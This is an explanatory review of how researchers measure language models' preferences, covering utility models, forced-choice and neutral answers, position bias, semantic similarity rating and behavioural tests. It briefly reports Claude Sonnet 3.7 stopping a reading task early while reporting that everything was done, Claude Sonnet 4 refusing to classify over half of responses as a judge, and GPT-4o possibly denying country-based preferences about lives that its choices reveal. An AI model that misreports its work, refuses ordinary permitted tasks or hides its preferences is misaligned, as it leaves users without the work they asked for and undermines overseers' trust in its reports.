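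### Turning choices into a scale

A utility is a number that represents how much a respondent values an option. The Bradley–Terry model, which Licht and colleagues used to score political texts, can also estimate utilities from a model's own choices. Rearranging its formula gives the gap between the utilities of options A and B:

u(A) − u(B) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the probability of choosing A over B. A model that chooses A 75% of the time has a utility gap of ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), which is ln 3, or about 1.1.

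Under the formula, if the model chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the utility gap between A and C should be about 2.2, and the model should choose A over C 90% of the time. If it usually chooses C over A instead, no set of utilities fits all three results.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different random-utility model in 1927, in which each option's utility on a given occasion comes from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

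probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If both variances are 1, choosing A 75% of the time implies a gap of 0.95 between the means. If A's variance is 3, the same 75% implies a gap of 1.35, because an option whose utility is less stable needs a larger gap to be chosen as often. Bradley–Terry can't represent this effect, since it assumes the same amount of noise for every option. When the variances are equal, the two models make nearly the same predictions.

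### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

In the leading application, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which state it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 states form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used about 9,000 of the most informative ones. They asked about each of these pairs 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

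More capable models chose the same outcome more consistently when the researchers repeated or reordered a question. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with an expected 25% if the choices were random. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had held back, with 92.0% accuracy for GPT-4o. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

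Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger. The trend is clear, but part of it may arise because larger models understand the outcomes better. A weak model that misunderstands an outcome will make inconsistent choices about it, regardless of its values.

The most widely noticed results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when the scale had a midpoint. The forced choice may have exposed a ranking that the model normally hides, or it may have created one where the model had none.

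The ten-to-one ratio may also be less extreme than it sounds. In the researchers' formula, utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a ratio of ten means that changing the country changes utility about as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. If a model barely responds to the number of lives, a slight preference between countries can produce that ratio.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

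Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested what happens when models don't have to choose. To rank stated preferences, they gave 24 models pairs from a list of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and asked which mattered more. They also ranked the values by which of two actions the models chose in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The models only said what they would do, unlike in experiments where they have to carry out the task they choose.

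In some versions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the question about abstract values allowed these answers, between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. The table shows how closely the two rankings matched in each version.

| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
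| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Both rankings left out neutral answers, which explains much of this pattern. In the second version, the stated ranking used only the pairs on which the model volunteered a preference. Forced answers to the other pairs had apparently been adding noise. The dilemmas still required a choice, so the ranking based on them had plenty of data. In the third version, some models answered almost every dilemma neutrally, leaving too few choices to rank 16 values stably. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models' statements and choices conflict.

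Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking that has enough data. Suppose a model compares privacy with the 15 other values, gives 14 neutral answers and prefers privacy once. Without the neutral answers, privacy has a win rate of 100%. If truthfulness wins 12 of its comparisons and loses 3, its win rate is 80%, so it ranks below privacy. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would give privacy 53% and reverse the order. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers because keeping them creates many ties, but a ranking with many ties may be the accurate one.

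A model may answer "depends", or give a rating of 3, because it was trained to hedge or because that is a sensible answer to a question that gives no circumstances. The high rates of neutral answers therefore don't show how often the models lacked a preference.

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is evidence for both sides. Forcing a model to rank abstract values seems to have produced some meaningless answers. But the forced choices in the dilemmas must have contained information, because random choices wouldn't match a ranking based on preferences the model volunteered.

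However, the models' choices didn't reliably follow their stated rankings. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, a few models chose more consistently with that ranking, but many, including the Claude models, chose less consistently.

### Always choosing the first option

Respondents can answer forced choices by habit, much as some always answer 3 on a Likert scale. The four invented respondents below choose between outcomes X and Y many times, with the options shown in each order.

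| Respondent | Chooses X when X is first | Chooses X when X is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly prefers X | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Leans towards X and towards the first option | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |

Averaging results across both option orders prevents position bias from creating a false preference, but it makes a respondent who always picks the first option look indifferent. Reporting the results for each order separately distinguishes that respondent from one who chooses at random.

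Mazeika and colleagues argue that when models have no neutral answer, they express indifference by always picking the option in the same position. They found that when GPT-4o was unsure, it tended to pick "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". In their example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car.

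They also report that utilities fit the choices much better after averaging the two orders, and call this strong evidence for their explanation. But averaging would improve the fit even if the habit had nothing to do with indifference, because it cancels a constant tendency to choose one position. The car example is better evidence, since the habit disappears when the stakes change. Even so, GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and have a position habit strong enough to hide that preference.

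The fourth respondent's answers show how to measure such a hidden preference. Converting each percentage into ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) puts the preference and the position habit on the same scale. When X is first, both favour the first option, and the probability of choosing it is 95%, or 2.94 on this scale. When Y is first, the habit still favours the first option but the preference favours the second, and the probability of choosing the first is 80%, or 1.39. Half the difference between these values is the preference for X, 0.78, and half the sum is the position habit, 2.17. Without the habit, this respondent would choose X 69% of the time, so the simple average of 57.5% across the two orders understates the preference. A similar calculation separates trait from bias with reverse-keyed items.

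This doesn't work if the model picks the first option every time, because ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) is then infinite. A researcher can instead improve one option in small steps. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it keeps choosing the first option until the offer reaches $6,000, either its habit of picking that option is hiding its preferences or it has no precise exchange rate between money and cars.

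Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer in larger models, but they haven't disappeared. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) asked four recent models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. It covered all 496 pairs of 32 qualities, each in both orders. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B each chose a different quality when the options swapped places in nearly half of the pairs with clear answers. The models answered without reasoning first, and many of the qualities were similar, which may have made these reversals more common.

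When the model's choice between two qualities changed with their order, Yazan counted half a win for each, which moves scores towards 50%. A score of 50% may therefore mean that a quality consistently beat half of its rivals, or that the model chose by position every time.

### Does improving an option make a model choose it more?

Utilities can fit the choices a researcher has collected and still fail to predict a model's choices when the options change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A gets better.

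When two versions of the same outcome appeared together, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so they clearly understood which was better. But when the versions were compared with other statements, the models' preference never fell from one step to the next in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences. This share averaged 80.1% for the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and 10.1% for a base model without instruction training.

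This test is strict because one small dip in six steps fails the whole sequence. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of sequences would pass. So the result is compatible with choices that move in the right direction, or stay the same, at more than 90% of steps. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

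The test is also lenient in that a flat sequence passes. A model that always chose "A" would get a perfect score, because averaging the two orders would give each version a 50% choice rate. The table therefore also includes the share of sequences with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
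|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent. But reasoning also made upward trends less common in all four models, so some of the improvement in coherence may come from flatter sequences. Flat sequences can be reasonable, for example if every version of a minor benefit loses to curing a disease.

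The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than Mini, both with and without reasoning, which counts against the claim that coherence always grows with scale. But three models from one family are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, which could explain Mini's coherence.

These results suggest that a single utility scale can predict most choices and still be unreliable about small differences. The researchers predicted held-out choices well, so the models were responding to the improvements. A utility scale is therefore more reliable evidence that a model prefers curing a disease to owning a mug than that it prefers one economic policy to a slightly different one.

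### One ordering or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model has only one ordering. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. In two tasks, the models judged which joke was funnier or which person a runaway car should hit. The other two were factual comparisons of city populations and isotope half-lives.

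The researchers tested whether the models' choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a model that chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should choose A over C at least 75% of the time. The models broke the rule more often than chance would explain if each had one ranking and the same kind of random noise on every item. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately, so they can't be explained just by mixing answers in the model's own voice with answers from prompts that had it play an expert, such as a professional comedian.

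The test doesn't rule out every model with a single ordering of the options. Thurstone's model, in the form that Mazeika and colleagues used, lets some options be noisier than others, which can be enough to break the rule. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −1, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. A then beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. But unequal noise can't explain a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time in every pairing.

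Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent orderings and follows one of them each time it answers. This can produce cycles. If a model follows the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The researchers combined several Bradley–Terry scales, each with its own weight, and estimated the number of scales from the data.

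The number of orderings needed ranged from one to almost five, the maximum allowed. Gemma 4 31B needed one ordering for the car dilemmas, and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed 4.9. In tests on artificial data, the method became less reliable with five orderings, so the highest counts are uncertain.

Using several orderings improved predictions of held-out choices most for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The improvement for jokes was small or absent, so the extra orderings the method found for jokes in five of the seven models are less convincing. Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas violated transitivity more than expected even though one ordering was enough to describe them, so competing orderings can't fully explain these violations.

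A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it used most. Population rankings have a correct answer, so the model was confused about a fact. Confusion could also explain a model's contradictory choices about outcomes, if it interprets an outcome differently each time.

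If the mixture account is right, a single utility scale describes an average that may not match any one conversation. A model that protects the young in 60% of its answers and people of high status in the other 40% would look mildly protective of the young on that scale, but each user would see one ordering or the other.

### What noise can't explain

The strongest defense of forced choice is that requiring an answer to every question can't easily make thousands of answers consistent. In a later version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a respondent that chose at random. The utilities predicted its held-out choices 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. When a respondent has no real preference between two options, its answers add noise, but repeating the question and balancing the order of the options brings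 the split close to 50%. Researchers can therefore detect indifference from forced choices, as long as they look at the percentages instead of a single answer.

The utilities also predict answers to open questions that list no options, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Consistent choices can also come from a simple rule rather than a preference. A model that always chose the longer description, for example, would have perfectly consistent "utilities" that reflected only length. Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks make such a rule unlikely, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The two models' utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the outcomes into six other languages, changed the labels or reworded the question. But every version required a choice,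 so these checks can't show what the models would have answered if they could decline.

A more direct test would apply the earlier check on removing a midpoint to pairs of outcomes. When a model answers "equal" or "depends" for a pair, the researcher would remove those options and make it choose, in both orders and several wordings. If the model picks the same outcome nearly every time, it had a leaning that its neutral answer didn't show. A model that chooses at random would pick the same outcome in both orders only about half the time, and a model that always picks "A" would never do so.

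## Do free-text answers or token probabilities work better than asking for a number?

Researchers can let a model answer in its own words, or read the probabilities it assigns to the options, instead of asking it for a number or a letter. A written answer leaves room for "it depends", and probabilities can reveal a slight leaning that wouldn't show up in a single number. But researchers still have to convert the text or the probabilities into a rating, and the method they choose affects the result.

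### Semantic similarity rating, step by step

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) propose a way to convert text into ratings. They designed it for persona answers, in which a model plays a shopper. The method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

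1. The researcher gives the model a shopper's age, income and other details, shows it a product and asks how likely it is to buy the product. The model writes a short answer.
2. The researcher writes five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The first expresses no intention to buy and the fifth a strong one.
3. The embedding model turns the answer and the five statements into vectors.
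4. The researcher calculates the cosine similarity between the answer and each statement. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.
5. The researcher converts the five similarities into probabilities.

If s(r) is the answer's similarity to the statement for rating r, and s(min) is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating r is

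p(r) = (s(r) − s(min)) ÷ Σ (s(k) − s(min))

where the sum runs over all five ratings k. Here are invented similarities for the answer "I'd probably give it a try if it isn't too expensive".

| Rating | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Sum | 2.70 | 0.20 | 100% |

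The mean of this distribution is 3.75. The subtraction matters because the five similarities are usually close together. "I'd never buy it" and "I'd certainly buy it" have opposite meanings, but both are about buying something, so their vectors are similar. Without the subtraction, every rating in the example would get a probability between 19% and 22%, and the mean would be 3.06.

Some of the spread in the result comes from the formula rather than the model's answer. The formula can raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is an optional setting, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Maier and colleagues used T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With T = 0.5, the probability of a 4 in the example would rise from 45% to 64% for the same answer.

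### Fifty-seven product surveys

Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In these surveys, 9,300 people in the United States each rated how likely they were to buy one product, from 1 to 5. Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and two work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. Both companies could benefit from a cheap substitute for consumer surveys.

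GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the participants. They either gave a number directly or wrote a short answer, which the researchers converted to a number by asking the same model to rate it or by using semantic similarity. The table shows the results when the models saw an image of each product.

| Method | GPT-4o, distribution | GPT-4o, ranking | Gemini, distribution | Gemini, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
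| Direct number | 0.26 | 82% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Text, rated by the same model | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 92% |
| Text, semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | 91% |

The distribution score is 1 minus the largest gap, at any rating, between the share of people and the share of simulated shoppers who gave that rating or lower. If 25% of people answer 3 or lower, but every simulated shopper does, the gap is 0.75 and the score is 0.25. GPT-4o's direct ratings came close to this example, since they were mostly 3s while most people chose 4 or 5.

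The paper's claim to reach "90% of human test–retest reliability" comes from the ranking score. The researchers split each survey's participants into two random halves, rather than surveying anyone twice, and measured how closely the halves' average ratings correlated across the 57 products. They then correlated one half's averages with those of the simulated shoppers, and divided the result by the correlation between the two human halves. The reported score comes from 2,000 such splits.

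A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the model predicted 90% of people's ratings, or that its averages correlated with theirs at 0.90. The plain correlation between GPT-4o's averages and people's was 0.72. Scores can also exceed 100%, because both human halves contain sampling error and a perfect prediction would not. If the two halves correlated at 0.64, a method that predicted every product's true average exactly would correlate at about 0.80 with either half and score 125%.

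The direct ratings ranked the products fairly well because the occasional 2s tended to go to less popular products and the occasional 4s to more popular ones. When the models read a description instead of seeing an image, GPT-4o's direct ratings beat semantic similarity at ranking, by 90% to 83%. The clearest advantage of semantic similarity is therefore a more realistic distribution of ratings. A company that only wants to know which of its ideas is most popular may gain little from it.

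### How much depends on the reference statements?

Maier and colleagues wrote six sets of reference statements and averaged the results. They describe the method as needing no training data, but they adjusted the statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys and acknowledge that nobody knows how well the statements would work on other surveys. They also tried three new sets of statements on one other question, about how relevant the product was. Semantic similarity scored 82% for ranking, compared with 91% when Gemini rated its own text.

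The choice of statements mattered most when Gemini answered without a shopper's details. Its ranking score was 50% with the best set of statements and 16% with the average of all sets. Its distribution score was 0.91 in both cases, higher than when it had the details. A method can therefore reproduce how often people choose each rating but reveal very little about which products they prefer.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) independently tested the conversion step with a slightly different formula. It used 17 short answers written by a person, each with an intended rating from 1 to 5. The reference statements were formal at first, such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor." Replacing them with more vivid ones, which mentioned being frustrated and angry, raised the number of exact matches with the intended ratings from 9 to 14.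 The paper also used those 17 answers to choose the method's settings, so the improvement may be smaller on other answers.

On a larger set of 69 answers, the embedding model that Maier and colleagues used gave the intended rating 77% of the time and was never more than one point off. But it gave the intended rating for only a third of the answers about importance. A second embedding model did equally badly on those, which suggests that the problem was the reference statements. This test isn't a replication of the 90% result, because it used no survey data from real respondents.

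Other researchers warn against relying on overall scores. Tigre and Souto's *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) points out that a simulated panel can match a survey's overall result but reverse the differences between groups. Maier and colleagues' simulated shoppers reproduced some differences by age and income but did not consistently reproduce those by gender, region or ethnicity. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares each model with a simple baseline that predicts people's answers from their demographics, because a similarity score can be high even when the simulation is poor.

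### Eight ways to get an answer

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a much larger scale, with 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models. The models were given descriptions of individual people and had to predict how they had answered four political surveys. Three surveys were about how people voted in American and German elections. Only the fourth, which had seven questions about social and cultural change, used a Likert scale.

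The researchers presented the options in four formats, with or without letters and in normal or reversed order. The last column of the table shows how well the largest models' predictions agreed across formats, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | How it produces an answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Reads the probabilities of the first token | 0.27 |
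| First token, restricted | Does the same but allows only valid options | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Reads the probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | The model writes one valid option | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | The model writes its reasons, then one valid option | 0.69 |
| Written distribution | The model writes a probability for every option | 0.60 |
| Open answer, one option | The model answers freely, then picks the option that fits its text | 0.76 |
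| Open answer, distribution | The model answers freely, then writes a probability for every option | 0.69 |

Token probabilities depended most on the format. They also predicted individuals' answers less well, partly because the first token often didn't correspond to any valid option. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, restricted choice scored more than 0.2 higher than first-token probabilities in the German surveys, which had nine or ten options, but only 0.02 to 0.03 higher in the American surveys. Free text also beat first-token probabilities, but it generally did no better than restricted choice and took far more computing.

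A method that predicts one person's answers well may not be the best for predicting a group's. Ahnert and colleagues compared the distribution of answers within groups, such as women or residents of one state. In all three election surveys, having the model write out a probability for every option worked better than restricted choice. On the Likert questions, it worked slightly worse than restricted choice, and having the model give reasons before choosing worked best.

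Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities at all. Their evidence is weaker for Likert items than for votes, because on the Likert questions the group distributions from token probabilities were not significantly worse than those from restricted choice. Their advice also doesn't cover the probability-weighted mean, which made AI judges more accurate, because they didn't test it. They used the most probable option to predict individuals' answers.

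### Matching people is not the same as finding a stance

These tests all use human answers as the standard. That standard is suitable when a model is asked to answer as a persona, but a model can predict what people want without wanting anything itself.

A model that only compares sentences can reproduce patterns in people's answers, though nobody would say it has opinions. *LLMs as survey respondents* describes research in which similarity in question wording explained 60% to 86% of the variance in people's answers to a leadership questionnaire. In another study, an embedding model answered a questionnaire about automated vehicles by choosing the response most similar to an earlier one. Its answers accounted for 40% of the correlations between people's answers.

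When a model is giving its own view, human-like variety in its answers can even be a fault. If a model firmly believes that it should finish its tasks, it should express strong agreement every time, however much people differ. Semantic similarity rating would make that view look less firm. Suppose the model's answer matches the reference statement for 5 word for word, so their similarity is 1, and its similarities to the statements for 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. The formula gives a 5 only 54% of the probability, and the mean rating is 4.2.

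The best way to check a model's answer about its own preferences is to compare it with the model's other answers, so it is useful to test whether the model expresses the same view in a number and in prose.

### Numbers and paragraphs about human rights

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. In one, a government requires people to do three months of community service after finishing their education. The researchers asked the models, without giving them a persona, whether the action was acceptable.

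In the Likert version, the models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The researchers read the probabilities of the five numbers, or sampled ten answers when a model's probabilities were unavailable. In the open version, each model wrote a paragraph five times, and GPT-4.1 classified the paragraphs on the same scale.

The two formats gave similar distributions for some models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, and very different ones for others, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The clearest figures come from 20 English scenarios that four people also rated. The researchers report each model's average as a difference from the people's average of 2.86, so adding 2.86 to that difference gives the model's approximate score. The table shows six of the eleven models.

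| Model | Number | Paragraph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 | −0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.95 | 2.63 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 3.20 | 3.04 | −0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.20 | 3.40 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.90 | 3.33 | +0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.10 | 3.71 | +0.61 |

The eleven models' average scores were all between 2.90 and 3.25 when they answered with numbers, but ranged from 2.26 to 3.71 when they wrote paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick seemed to have almost the same attitude to restricting rights when they gave numbers, but the average scores for their paragraphs were nearly a point and a half apart. The numerical averages near 3 don't show that the models chose the midpoint, since they may have endorsed mild restrictions and rejected severe ones.

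Across all eleven models, the average change was only 0.06, because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

Samway and colleagues emphasise that nine models differed significantly from people when they wrote paragraphs and none did when they gave numbers, but this comparison is less informative than it seems. Mistral Medium 3's ratings were 0.39 points above people's and its paragraphs 0.28 points above, yet only the smaller difference was statistically significant. In addition, the people gave only numbers, and they disagreed widely, with individual averages ranging from 2.10 to 3.60.

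The cause of the changes is also unclear. The open prompt removed the scale, but it also asked the model to explain its reasoning, while the Likert prompt demanded only a number. Having the model explain its reasoning and then choose a number, as a third version, would separate the two effects.

Earlier studies disagree about how well models' answers match across formats. Moore and colleagues (2024) found large models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of their questions. Ahnert and colleagues cite *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) as finding that models chose different options when the prompt specified an answer format or told them to take a clear stance. The human-rights results suggest that both findings could be right, because models can be consistent on average even if some change their answers a great deal.

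When the formats disagree, it isn't obvious which one to believe. Samway and colleagues prefer the paragraphs because they are closer to how people use chatbots. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict what a model will tell users, but it doesn't make the paragraphs a more stable measure of the model's views. GPT-3.5's paragraphs received an average score of 2.82 for scenarios in Spanish and 4.6 for the same scenarios in Hindi, although machine translation errors may explain some of the gap. Samway and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, in which changing the prompt affected results from both token probabilities and open answers.

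### Errors in turning prose into a number

To compare a written paragraph with a numerical rating, a judge first has to convert the paragraph into a rating, and judges don't always agree. Two people who classified 100 of the paragraphs in the human-rights study chose the same category for 56. GPT-4.1 agreed exactly with one of them on 80% and with the other on 62%, and it was within one point of each on at least 97%. GPT-4.1 therefore seems about as reliable as a human judge, but changes of a few tenths of a point, like GPT-4o's in the table, could easily come from the judge. The judge is a less likely explanation for the larger changes, because one that was too harsh or too lenient would move every model's rating in the same direction.

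The choice of judge can also determine whether responses get classified at all. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4, but it refused to classify more than half of them.

Semantic similarity avoids refusals but makes more mistakes than language models do. On Vera Pichardo's 69 written answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the intended rating 87% of the time and GPT-4o at least 80%, compared with 65% to 77% for the embedding models. The language models were never more than one point off.

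Vera Pichardo argues that semantic similarity is still useful because it is independent of the model that wrote the text. In a test of this, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers, each meant to express a particular rating, and then rated them. It matched the intended rating for 73% of them, compared with 50% for semantic similarity, but its ratings were 0.23 points too low on average. The bias was strongest for mildly negative answers, which it rated 0.66 points too low. GPT-4o made similar mistakes on the same texts, so most of the error doesn't seem to come from a model rating its own writing.

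The errors from semantic similarity varied much more than Claude's (a variance of 0.87 compared with 0.21), but they nearly cancelled out, averaging +0.08. Smaller errors are an advantage when a researcher needs to classify individual answers, although Vera Pichardo describes Claude's smaller variance as "compression", which sounds like a fault. Large random errors also widen the distribution of ratings, which could make simulated shoppers look more varied, and therefore more like people, without making any of their ratings more accurate.

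Hedged answers are hard to score, whether by semantic similarity or with a judge. An answer such as "It was decent but had some issues" resembles several reference statements, so semantic similarity spreads the probability among them. A judge must decide whether a paragraph with arguments on both sides is neutral or gives qualified approval. In the human-rights study, the two human judges agreed on only 2 of GPT-4o's 11 paragraphs (18%), though this is a small sample.

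If a judge gives a hedged paragraph a 3, that rating is as ambiguous as a midpoint rating from the model itself. But the paragraph often shows whether the answer is balanced, depends on the circumstances or avoids a position, so the judge should record these as separate categories before anyone calculates an average.

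## Do a model's ratings match what it does?

A model's ratings and its written descriptions of its preferences are both self-reports, so training that shapes one can shape the other. The choices a model makes are a more independent check on its ratings.

Behaviour is an imperfect standard for checking ratings because it also depends on instructions and framing. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models read letters in a virtual building. Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped early and reported that it had answered everything. When the researchers told it how many of the 20 letters in a room it had read, it finished every letter before moving on. When they told it that the building held 80 letters, it tried to read all 80.

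The order of the options also affects a model's choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two work tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first one by odds of about 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first option when choosing between work tasks but the second when choosing between questions. Reasoning before choosing reduces this bias. Given two equally attractive work tasks, a model with the average bias would choose the one in its favoured position about 64% of the time if it reasoned first and 92% if it didn't. So when a model's ratings and choices disagree, bias in the choices may be the reason.

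### Claude models choose what to read

Tagliabue and Dung first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about. They asked the question in three wordings, 100 times each, and counted keywords in the answers. Sonnet 4 was very consistent. It mentioned consciousness 80 times when it could "select anything" and 79 times when it had "complete freedom". With the same change of wording, Opus 4's mentions of consciousness fell from 74 to 49, and Sonnet 3.7's mentions of AI fell from 78 to 39.

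The researchers then built four rooms with 20 letters each. One room held letters on the topics the model had named, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. Each session began with a tour that showed the model the start of every letter. The model could then move freely between the rooms.

Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it explored freely. In the second, it had 200 coins to spend, and once it had read four letters, entering a room cost 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the third, entering a room earned coins instead, with 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for criticism. The table shows the share of letters that came from the favourite-topic room. A share of 25% would mean no preference.

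| Model | Free | With costs | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 read more letters on its favourite topics than on anything else in all three conditions, although its lead narrowed to 3.6 letters against 3.3 critical ones when criticism paid best. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when exploring freely, but with rewards it read 4.6 critical letters per session and only 2.5 on its favourite topics. Sonnet 3.7 showed no preference when exploring freely, and about half the letters it read were critical when those paid best. It averaged 1,150 coins in these sessions because it kept walking in and out of the best-paid room without reading anything.

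Choosing the favourite topics 25% of the time when they cost ten times more is weaker evidence of a strong preference than Tagliabue and Dung argue, because the coins bought nothing except entry to rooms. A model paid once to enter and could then read every letter inside. In the sessions where the researchers recorded the total, Opus 4 never finished with fewer than 128 of its 200 coins. The percentages also include the four letters that each model read before the coins appeared, which made up more than a third of all the letters in the reward condition.

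The free sessions are better evidence. What Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 said they wanted to discuss matched what they chose to read. The researchers call this a reliable correlation, but report shares of letters, not correlation coefficients. Also, the alternatives were chores and insults, which many readers would avoid whatever their favourite topics. A stricter test would add a room with another model's favourite topics.

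Sonnet 3.7's even split may reflect a rule for covering every room rather than indifference. In four of its ten free sessions, it read exactly two letters from each room.

### A well-being score that changes with the formatting

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave a 42-item questionnaire about qualities such as autonomy and purpose in life to the three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open-weight model based on Llama. The items come from the psychologist Carol Ryff's well-being scale, and the researchers reworded those that only suited a human life. The models answered for themselves, rating each item from 1 to 7 in a separate conversation.

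The researchers repeated the questionnaire about 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with each of five changes to it. Three changed only the answer's format: the model had to put it in a code block, end sentences with mathematical symbols, or add a flower emoji after every word. In the fourth, the model first judged whether a dialogue between two people about self-doubt was fit for a newspaper. In the fifth, the prompt told the model to assume that it disliked cats. The table shows the average totals. Totals can range from 42 to 294, and higher totals mean greater well-being.

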